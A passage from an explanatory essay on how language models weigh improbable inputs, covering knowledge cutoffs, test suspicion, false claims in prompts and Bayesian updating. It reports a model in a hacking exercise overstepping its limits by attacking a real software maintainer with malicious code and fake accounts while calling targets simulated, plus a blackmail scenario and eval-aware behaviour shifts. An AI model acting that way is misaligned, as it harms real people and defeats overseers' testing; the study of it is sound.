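But labels can't disguise a prompt from a predictor that has learned that people write prompts with false labels. Some facts are also much easier to check than to invent. Nobody is known to have found the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. If a user writes a fake newspaper from the distant future that claims to give these factors, the predictor could multiply them and find that the product isn't RSA-2048. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that one can keep a capable predictor from recognising prompts. They would rather have it recognise the prompt and still predict what would follow if the document were real.

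They also suggest asking for less. A user could order requests from most to least likely, see how the quality of the answers changes, and stop where it no longer improves. Asking a predictor for a complete solution it can't produce makes an AI author more probable and gains nothing.

Reaching the same goal in many small steps isn't safe if each output becomes the next input, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing over a year. Separate requests avoid this problem, but their risks can add up. If each request has an independent 1 per cent chance of showing a manipulator's work, 100 requests have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The total risk stays nearer 1 per cent if the predictor gives almost the same probabilities every time and the 1 per cent mostly reflects the user's uncertainty about what those probabilities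 are.

### Limits that no request removes

Users might try to rule out an AI by describing a world in which one could hardly exist, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. That makes it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI later in the story, but one might already exist and have faked the disaster. If a manipulator can fake any observation, the probability the predictor assigns to one already existing limits how unlikely a safe request can be.

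The predictor's inference depends on its own probabilities, which could differ from the user's. A user might think nuclear war is a fairly likely way for AI research to stop, while the predictor, trained on enough information about international politics, assigns it a lower probability than a hidden AI.

Training only on older data would lower the limit, because the chance of a powerful AI was smaller in the past. Hubinger and colleagues note that this gives up recent data and restricts what a user can ask. It also doesn't address the problem of simulations, since a simulator could produce evidence from any date. For that, they would prefer a predictor that considers only the physical process by which its developers collect data, and not every process that might generate the same text. They think being confident that a predictor works this way will probably require examining its internal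 workings.

### A prompt is not an attack

Once a company releases a language model, nearly everything the model receives is a prompt. The model would therefore be right to conclude that an unlikely input is a prompt, but that is little evidence of whether the contents are true. Suppose an input that is certainly a prompt reports an event with a prior probability of one in 10,000. If the event happened, one user in 100 would paste the report into a prompt, and if it didn't, one user in 10 million would invent the same report. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, so the odds are about 10 to 1 that the event happened.

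Similarly, someone testing the system may use real reports, invented ones or a mixture, and usually wants to see how the system responds, not to make it believe something false. The system can answer assuming for the sake of argument that the report is true, or say how likely it thinks the report is to be true, without distrusting the rest of its evidence.

A hostile manipulator chooses evidence for its effect, so everything the manipulator could have controlled is suspect, including any apparent confirmation. If the predictor's task is to continue the text, it may also start to predict what the manipulator would write. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as the real danger, since a model that merely writes longer prompts or predicts itself is useless, and companies therefore have a commercial reason to fix it.

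Most manipulators are human, and the odds that one of them sent a message can be simple to calculate. If a genuine message telling an assistant to transfer all of a firm's money arrives once in 100,000 messages and a forged one arrives once in 10,000, the odds are 10 to 1 that the message is forged. A forger has an obvious reason to write that message, so p, the probability that a forger would write it, is not small. The assistant should check with the firm through a channel the forger doesn't control.

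The best explanation for other unlikely inputs depends on which rival hypothesis would have produced the input in question. A story with a neat plot and no independent corroboration is probably fiction, and text that matches the model's own earlier answer is probably that answer. A report of an event in a fast-moving field, with the usual details, may only show that the world has changed since training. The hypothesis that a hidden superhuman AI is responsible needs both a reasonably high prior probability and a reason the AI would have picked this input, and the input's improbability alone provides neither.

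### Do trained assistants still work as predictors?

Before releasing a language model as an assistant, developers train it further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that this training might only select one of the predictor's possible continuations, or it might turn the model into something other than a predictor. In the second case, none of their methods for making predictors safe would apply.

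*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) describes the appeal of a pure predictor. If asked for a lot of paperclips, the predictor would describe someone buying them in a shop, because that is the most likely way for the request to come true. A commenter objected that typing "you are a very smart researcher" is different from making the model's internal picture of the world contain one. A user who doesn't know which condition a prompt has imposed can't work out that condition's natural probability, and so can't apply the formula for the odds.

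In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged that training purely on prediction had continued to produce predictors as models grew. He thought a small amount of training by reward mostly brings out a character the model could already imitate. But he expected that a lot of such training on long tasks, such as running a business, would produce agents with goals of their own.

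Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a version of the view that assistants are characters a predictor has learned to play. They find that the predictor still infers a text's source after the extra training, at least outside conversations. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the technical ending of a programmer's notebook file instead of a poem, as if it had found the words inside such a file.

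They also use this kind of inference to explain a puzzling effect of training. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for sometimes begin to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Suppose the prior probability that the assistant's character is malicious is 1 per cent. If a malicious character would write insecure code unasked half the time and a decent one 1 per cent of the time, one example raises the probability of malice to about 34 per cent. If both would write it when asked, a requested example is no evidence of malice.

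However, Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that this further training simply conditions a predictor on new evidence. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for help with a pleasant problem about dice if it lands heads or with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message rather than answer it, the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent.

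A pure predictor should have given heads and tails about equal probability. Across 50 variants, which used different tasks and swapped heads and tails, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model, trained only on prediction, typically gave each outcome a probability near 50 per cent.

Self-reference complicates the question further. *the void*, a 2025 essay, advises developers not to make an assistant think of itself as a next-word predictor, partly because this doesn't settle what the assistant should say. A predictor continuing its own output has the same problem. On this view, the model is the simulator and the assistant is a character in the simulation. Given an unlikely input, the model might assign most of the probability to the input being a prompt, while the character takes the user at their word.

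## How do language models treat true events that they find implausible?

A language model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data end. Companies release a model months after its cutoff, and people keep using it for a year or more, so users often mention events that are not in its training data. Some of those events would have seemed very unlikely before they happened.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots the same question about the raid, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that any such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's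 chatbot didn't make this mistake.

That version of ChatGPT had a September 2024 cutoff, but Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that the cutoff doesn't explain the answer. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the first answer probably came from a failure to search. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on the answer. But old information is especially likely to be wrong when a question takes a startling event for granted, so suspicion was a reason to search harder.

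### What the training data's silence is worth

Training data that end in September 2024 won't contain a report of American forces capturing Maduro in January 2026, whether or not they did. The absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence against the capture.

If an event is supposed to have happened before the training data ends, the lack of any mention of it can be strong evidence against it. Suppose the training data would have a 99.99 per cent chance of mentioning a real American invasion of Venezuela in 2019. Finding no mention of one then divides the odds on it by 10,000. ChatGPT's flat denial would have been a good answer to a question about 2019. To tell whether an event falls before or after the end of its training data, a model needs to know when the event is supposed to have happened, and a sensible idea of today's date helps.

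### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google announced its model Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, in Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025). *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces an account by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had tried the model the day before the announcement. The model denied that it was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it replied that he had made them with generative AI, and cited small details in genuine thumbnails as proof. He then noticed that the web search tool was off, and once he turned it on, the model accepted the date. He thought he might have been given an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation.

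The model's reasoning was partly defensible, because all its evidence came through Karpathy, and somebody who can forge one article can forge ten, so the tenth added little to the first. But even a single batch of articles should have been strong evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 would forge articles from 2025 if it were still 2024, and one in ten would respond to the model's doubts with real articles if it were 2025. The articles then have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of 2025. A model that still thinks 2024 more probable must have started with odds of less than 1 to 1,000 that the year was 2025.

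If a company releases a language model ten months after its training cutoff and withdraws it fourteen months later, every user message arrives between ten and twenty-four months after the cutoff. With no other information, the model should guess that the date is about seventeen months after the cutoff rather than assume that no time has passed.

Models may get this wrong because every text in their training data with a date after the cutoff was fiction, a forecast or a mistake, since no genuine ones existed yet. A model that learned to treat such texts as invented would have been right throughout its training but wrong in most conversations afterwards. Nobody has shown that this happened to Gemini 3. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, guesses instead that Google trained the model on so many tests that it came to expect them everywhere.

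In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning, the text it produces before answering, treated the date as part of "a purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary. In another conversation, its reasoning treated Gemini 3 itself as nonexistent. Its editing suggestions contained no hint of any of this. When she gave it a casual programming task and asked for the probability that it was being evaluated, the answers ranged from 10 to 65 per cent.

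The habit continued for at least a few months. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly told one user who led the US Department of War, but its reasoning first considered whether the news in its search results was satire or came from an alternate reality. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time constructing hypothetical scenarios first.

People wrote up these anecdotes because they were strange, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model doubted the date. They do show that a model can call an event fictional in its reasoning while treating it as real in its answer.

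### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured a similar mismatch in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They estimated the year a model treats as the present in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it the words "In 1960 there" and checked whether it gave more probability to "was" and "were" or to "is", "are" and "will". They repeated the second test for each year in a range and took the first year for which the present and future verbs were more probable.

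In 13 models trained only to predict text, the verbs gave a good estimate of the cutoff, with an average error of about ten months. The estimate was a year or two too early for eight models and too late for only one. Asking these models for the year worked badly. The answers from one small model, OLMo2-1B, varied by about 15 years depending on the wording of the question. After further training to follow instructions, it consistently answered 2023, which was correct for its data.

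The researchers then tried to change the year by putting a sentence such as "The current year is 2058" in the system prompt. They tested 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained on such prompts gave the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they added 200 years to the dates in the instruction-training data. The resulting model gave the year as 2223, but its verbs implied 2022.

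Larger models did somewhat better, but size alone wasn't enough. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it was given and used matching verbs in 53.3 per cent of cases, while Qwen3.5-9B used matching verbs in only 1.1 per cent. Editing a model's weights could change either the stated year or the verbs, but no single edit changed both.

The 1.7 per cent figure overstates the problem for ordinary use. A model trained on text about the 1960s has good evidence against a prompt saying that the year is 1923, so it may be right to continue "In 1960 there" with "was". This reasoning doesn't apply to years after the training cutoff, which made up nearly two thirds of the test. But most of those years were decades or centuries away, and in practice a model has to adjust by only a year or two. When the researchers told the small model that the year was 2029, its switch from past to future tense moved to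 exactly 2029. When they told it that the year was 2058, the switch moved only to 2030.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model believes reports of recent events. It suggests that putting the date in the system prompt, as Google did with Gemini 3, can teach a model to give the date when asked without changing everything else that depends on it.

### Questions about the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six chatbots that could search the web get recent events right. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers wrote 150 questions from that day's BBC News reports in six languages, for a total of 2,100. Every question stated the current date, asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and offered five possible answers.

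| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly 94 per cent of the questions correctly in the same month that its reasoning treated news as satire. Any doubt about the date in its reasoning rarely prevented a correct answer.

In a separate test, disabling web search reduced accuracy from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Over 70 per cent of all errors came from failing to find the right source, and a chatbot that found it nearly always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 per cent, where the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

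Multiple-choice questions also make disbelief hard to detect, because a chatbot that thinks an event is fictional can still pick the answer that fits the story. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points on average, but they don't attribute this to disbelief. They also didn't compare startling events with ordinary ones, so we can't tell from their results whether implausibility itself causes errors.

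Making chatbots more willing to accept surprising premises would also make them more likely to accept false ones. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored at least 88 per cent fell to between 19 and 70 per cent.

### Improbable sentences and impossible ones

The probability a language model gives a sentence doesn't always reflect how likely the described event is. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones. Models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 sometimes gave a higher probability to a sentence in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket, which is impossible, than to one in which an explorer does, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. Under certain conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking the unlikely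 event above the impossible one.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity instead of the probabilities the models give to words. They found patterns that separated possible, impossible and nonsensical sentences more reliably than earlier studies had suggested. Both their results and the earlier ones can be true, since a model might represent these differences without using them when it predicts words. Either way, the probability a model gives to the text of a news report is a poor measure of how likely the event was.

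### How much surprise is normal?

Suppose 3,000 startling events each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. A model should then predict about three of them in the year after its training cutoff. The probability that none happens is about 5 per cent over one year and about 0.25 per cent over two. Finding one such event in a year's news is therefore roughly in line with what the model should predict, and finding none would be slightly more suspicious.

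Thirty such events in one year would be hard to explain by chance. They might be fabricated, or they might not be independent, because something changed after the cutoff and made many of them more likely at once.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good example. For more than 160 years, nobody could prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

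Consider a model with an earlier cutoff whose user mentions this proof. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent probability to AI having become much better at mathematics since its cutoff, in which case there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has proved the hypothesis by now. Otherwise the chance is one in 10,000. The overall prior is then:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

The prior probability of a proof is about one in 200. The model also has to consider how often people falsely claim that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Someone inventing a mathematical breakthrough might well choose the Riemann hypothesis because it is so famous, much as a hoaxer inventing a card hand would choose thirteen spades. Suppose that one message in 10,000 mentions the proof if it exists, and one in a million claims there is a proof if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, which raises the probability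 of a proof to about a third. At that probability, the model would be overconfident if it either called the claim false or repeated it as fact.

The result depends heavily on what the model already knows about the period since its cutoff. If it has confirmed from other news that AI has become much better at mathematics, the prior rises to one in 20, and the same message raises the probability of a proof to 84 per cent. A model that dismisses each surprising report separately as absurd has no reason, after rejecting the first true report, to find the next one more plausible.

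The model could also search the web. Suppose it starts with a 34 per cent probability that the proof exists, and that it would find several reports of the proof with probability 0.9 if the proof existed and 0.001 if the user's claim was false. Finding them raises the probability to 99.8 per cent. But if the model thinks half of all false claims come from testers who also control its search results, finding the reports has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and raises the probability to about 48 per cent.

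A model that strongly suspects it is being tested can become nearly impossible to correct, because it can imagine a tester who controls every source. The remedy is to estimate how often testers do this. If only one false claim in 100 comes with forged search results, the probability that the claim is true is about 98 per cent after the search.

If the proof is written in Lean, the model can also check it by computer. As with the factors of RSA-2048, a fake is much harder to produce than to detect. Once the model has run the checker on the file and confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, it no longer needs to trust whoever supplied the file, though it still needs to trust the computer that ran the checker.

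### What suspicion of a test does to conduct

Blair lost nothing when Gemini treated her newsletter as fiction, because good editing advice is the same whether or not the events are real. The same mistake could do much more harm when a model can act on the world, because it might take actions that are acceptable only in a simulation.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software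 project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was attacking as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model decided that the maintainer was simulated. The model often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI too. But a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file, so Järviniemi and colleagues judged that the file didn't favour either explanation.

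The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and looked for them in the models' answers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they saw no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Careless reasoning would probably produce some mistakes in each direction. These mistakes look more like rationalisation because they all favour the conclusion that lets the model continue its task.

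To test whether the belief caused the behaviour, the researchers recreated the moment before the attack. On long tasks, models periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

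After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognised in its reasoning that its alignment might be under test.

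If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Anthropic had found something similar when it investigated earlier incidents, including one in which the same model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from that incident, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems. Clearer signs that the situation was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

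A weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations. A model that suspected this was correct, and it might have treated a real person differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also mentioned one while attacking real people.

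A model's behaviour also varies with the kind of test it suspects. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports on three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, Gemini plays an AI at a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive who is about to delete it is having an affair. Gemini behaved unethically less often than its average when it identified a trap or a safety test in its reasoning, and more often when it identified a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run it called the affair part of "a classic puzzle setup" and concluded that the solution was blackmail. These are correlations, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the suspicion caused the behaviour.

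Even an honest and well-founded belief that a situation is simulated may not be enough to justify a harmful act. Let q be the probability that the target is real, H the harm if it is, and G the benefit of completing the task. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if:

G > q × H

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, acting is justified only when q, the probability that the environment is real, is below 0.1 per cent. A model that assigns a 99 per cent probability to being in a simulation should hold back, because the expected harm is ten times the benefit. When Mythos 5 encountered signs that it was on the real internet, it several times reasoned that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but it needed to check whether the step would be acceptable in both cases.

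## How do language models treat false claims placed before them?

A model that believed every surprising report would never deny a real event, but it would also accept any falsehood a user typed. Suppose the system prompt includes the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model might repeat this only because it is in the prompt. It might reason from the claim, such as by warning a visitor to Canada's capital about the altitude. Or it might accept the claim as true, stating it as its own knowledge and defending it against someone who denies it.

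### Going along with the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would believe any statement placed in its prompt. Safety testers could then tell it, for instance, that nobody was testing it. As a baseline, they measured how a small unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, responds to false statements inside a tag labelled "facts" in the system prompt. Some statements are absurd, such as that light travels more slowly than sound, some are subtly wrong, and some describe invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

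In a test with 80 of these statements, the model went along with the false claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but it did so without attributing the claim to the prompt in only 8 per cent. Other tasks required the model to use the claim to debug code, work out consequences or estimate a quantity, such as the elevation of Canada's capital. When it went along with the claim in these tasks, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt.

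Sutradhar and Roger also asked the model whether each claim was accurate, then told it twice that reliable sources disagreed. The model asserted the claim both at the start and at the end in 0.6 per cent of 320 conversations. This low rate doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims, because a model that gives in to anyone who contradicts it would score just as low on true claims.

The model's internal activity is better evidence of how it treats a false claim. A *Jacobian lens* translates activity partway through a model's calculation into the words that activity makes the model more likely to produce. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words had meanings like "false" or "wrong", in English or Chinese. The average count was 0.534 just after the model had read a false claim and 0.007 after a true one. The model's activity therefore distinguished false claims from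 true ones before it began to answer.

They then trained the model on documents that treated thousands of false claims as true, putting each document's claim in the tag before it. After training on 10,000 claims, the model followed new false claims without mentioning the prompt in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent. A model trained in this way maintained false claims through both rebuttals in 47 per cent of conversations, and it used words for falsehood about as rarely after false claims (0.013) as after true ones (0.010). But the count of these words barely predicted which individual claims this model would defend, so it is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single claim.

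A model can also act on a false situation without saying whether it thinks the situation is real. Sutradhar and Roger ran a blackmail scenario much like the one Google DeepMind used with Gemini. An unmodified model with 27 billion parameters used an executive's affair as leverage in 121 of 240 runs. They don't infer from such behavior that a model believes the scenario, since it might act the same way if it were only playing along.

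### Claims dated after the cutoff

The trained models were least likely to adopt claims about events after their cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the models having no knowledge of such events, so that they treat the claim as coming from the prompt. They report this pattern for the trained models but not for the unmodified one. On every test of whether they used a claim, the trained models did worse than models trained on that claim alone.

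A model can sensibly attribute a claim to the prompt when the claim is about an event after its training cutoff. If a prompt says that Tom Hanks retired from acting in February 2026, a model with an earlier cutoff has no evidence against the claim, but the prompt is its only source. It might consider the claim quite probable and still say "according to the information provided". When a model says this about the claim that light is slower than sound, it is probably distancing itself from an error. Sutradhar and Roger count both answers as failures to believe, so a low score on events after the cutoff doesn't show that a model rejects them.

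### False claims in the training data

Training can make a model repeat a falsehood without making it rely on it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In *Guess the Capital*, a game that turns factual answers into a scored choice of card, the false training raised the rate of choices matching the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

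Asking a model a factual question can therefore exaggerate how much a falsehood affects its decisions. It can also miss an effect. For some facts, the models still answered correctly, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The models generated claims that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated number. The misleading wording had this effect even when the training text kept the number at 24, so correcting a figure may not remove the false impression.

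### Fabricated evidence

A bare false claim is easier to reject than one that comes with apparent support. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on genuine news articles on eight subjects, including health and sport. The easy claims contradict well-known facts, while the hard ones stay close to the article but change its meaning. GPT-4.1 also wrote evidence for each claim and revised it over several rounds to remove conflicts with common knowledge. Human experts rated the credibility of the finished evidence at an average of 3.79 out of 5.

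Seven models, counting one twice (with reasoning on and off), then rated the claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows their average ratings of the hard claims.

| Model | No evidence | Unrevised evidence | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
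| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report an average rise in ratings of 93.0 per cent. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, but GPT-5's rating of the hard claims rose by about half the length of the scale. The unrevised evidence made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, as it should if clumsy support is more common for false claims than for true ones. With the revised evidence, reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, perhaps because the model elaborated on the premises instead of checking them.

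The evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29 per cent of cases after seeing fabricated evidence.

Some rise in belief was reasonable, however. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20 per cent, and credible-looking reports are ten times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. The reports should then raise the probability to 71 per cent. A model that meets mostly genuine reports would be right to respond this way, even though every claim in this experiment was false. The size of the rise is an error only if the model underestimated how often people fabricate such evidence.

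True statements can mislead a model too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours. The models saw true fragments that didn't establish the rumours, yet 12 of the models accepted more than 65 per cent of the rumours.

### Two errors, one threshold

A model that rejects every claim would score perfectly on a test made up only of false ones, but it would also reject true claims, as ChatGPT did when it denied that American forces had captured Maduro. A fair test therefore includes both true and false claims and measures two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of true claims the model accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of false claims it accepts.

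Suppose a model gives every claim a plausibility score and accepts those above some threshold. The scores of false claims are normally distributed around 0 and those of true claims around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how raising the threshold affects 900 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Truths rejected | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
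| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 143 | 16 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 450 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 757 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 avoids 14 false beliefs at the price of 307 more rejected truths. The model is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Its ability to do that is the distance between the two distributions, which one can recover from the two rates:

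distance = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84.1%) is 1. The distance is 2 in every row.

Where to put the threshold depends on how common true claims are and how much each error costs. A model should accept a claim when:

[P(true) / P(false)] × likelihood ratio > cost of accepting a falsehood / cost of rejecting a truth

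For these scores, the likelihood ratio is 1 at a score of 1. With nine true claims for every false one, a threshold of 1 is right if accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. If both errors are equally bad, the model should accept claims much more readily, with a threshold slightly below 0.

Better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other. Suppose the model searches the web before scoring each claim, which raises the average score of true claims from 2 to 3. With a threshold of 2, it still accepts 84.1 per cent of true claims but only 2.3 per cent of false ones, down from 15.9 per cent.

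Wan and colleagues propose a remedy in which another model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about the intent behind it. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's average rating of the hard false claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But a warning that made GPT-5 distrust all evidence would have produced the same fall. Testing whether the warnings improve its judgement would also require attaching them to genuine evidence for true claims.

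### Real, fake or too early to say

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on true claims, false claims and claims that nobody can yet verify. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and people then checked the claims. The models under test saw evidence available three days before the event, on the day, or three days after, and had to answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". The correct answer depended on what the evidence could establish at that point, so before the event it was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of the claims.

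The table gives the accuracy of five models, and of a rule that always answers "ambiguous".

| Model | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

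Before the event, the smaller Llama model looked far more careful than the larger one, which usually gave a definite answer without enough evidence. Once the evidence was available, the smaller model did much worse. GPT-5.2 was likewise more accurate than GPT-5.1 before the event but less accurate afterwards, as one would expect if it was mainly more cautious. Always answering "ambiguous" requires no judgement, yet it beats all 18 models in the main test before the event. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights the three answers equally, and GPT-5.2 had the highest such score before the event.

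Xu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.2's answers to the 1,390 claims that the evidence available on the day showed to be fake. The model called only three of them (0.22 per cent) real, but it called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer to another 83. They attribute these 230 missed fakes, 16.55 per cent of the total, to excessive caution.

GPT-5.2's overall accuracy on the day implies that it correctly judged 73 per cent of the claims that weren't fake. That figure combines real claims with unverifiable ones, so it isn't a hit rate. But it shows that a model can accept almost no fakes and still make many mistakes about other claims.

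### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

To say whether a model responds too strongly to a claim, one needs a standard for how far its beliefs should move. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying models' tendency to agree with their users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it gives when asked, and compares changes in them with Bayes' rule. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, instead used the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". For two such options c1 and c2 and evidence x, they compared:

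expected update = log [P(x | c1) / P(x | c2)]

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

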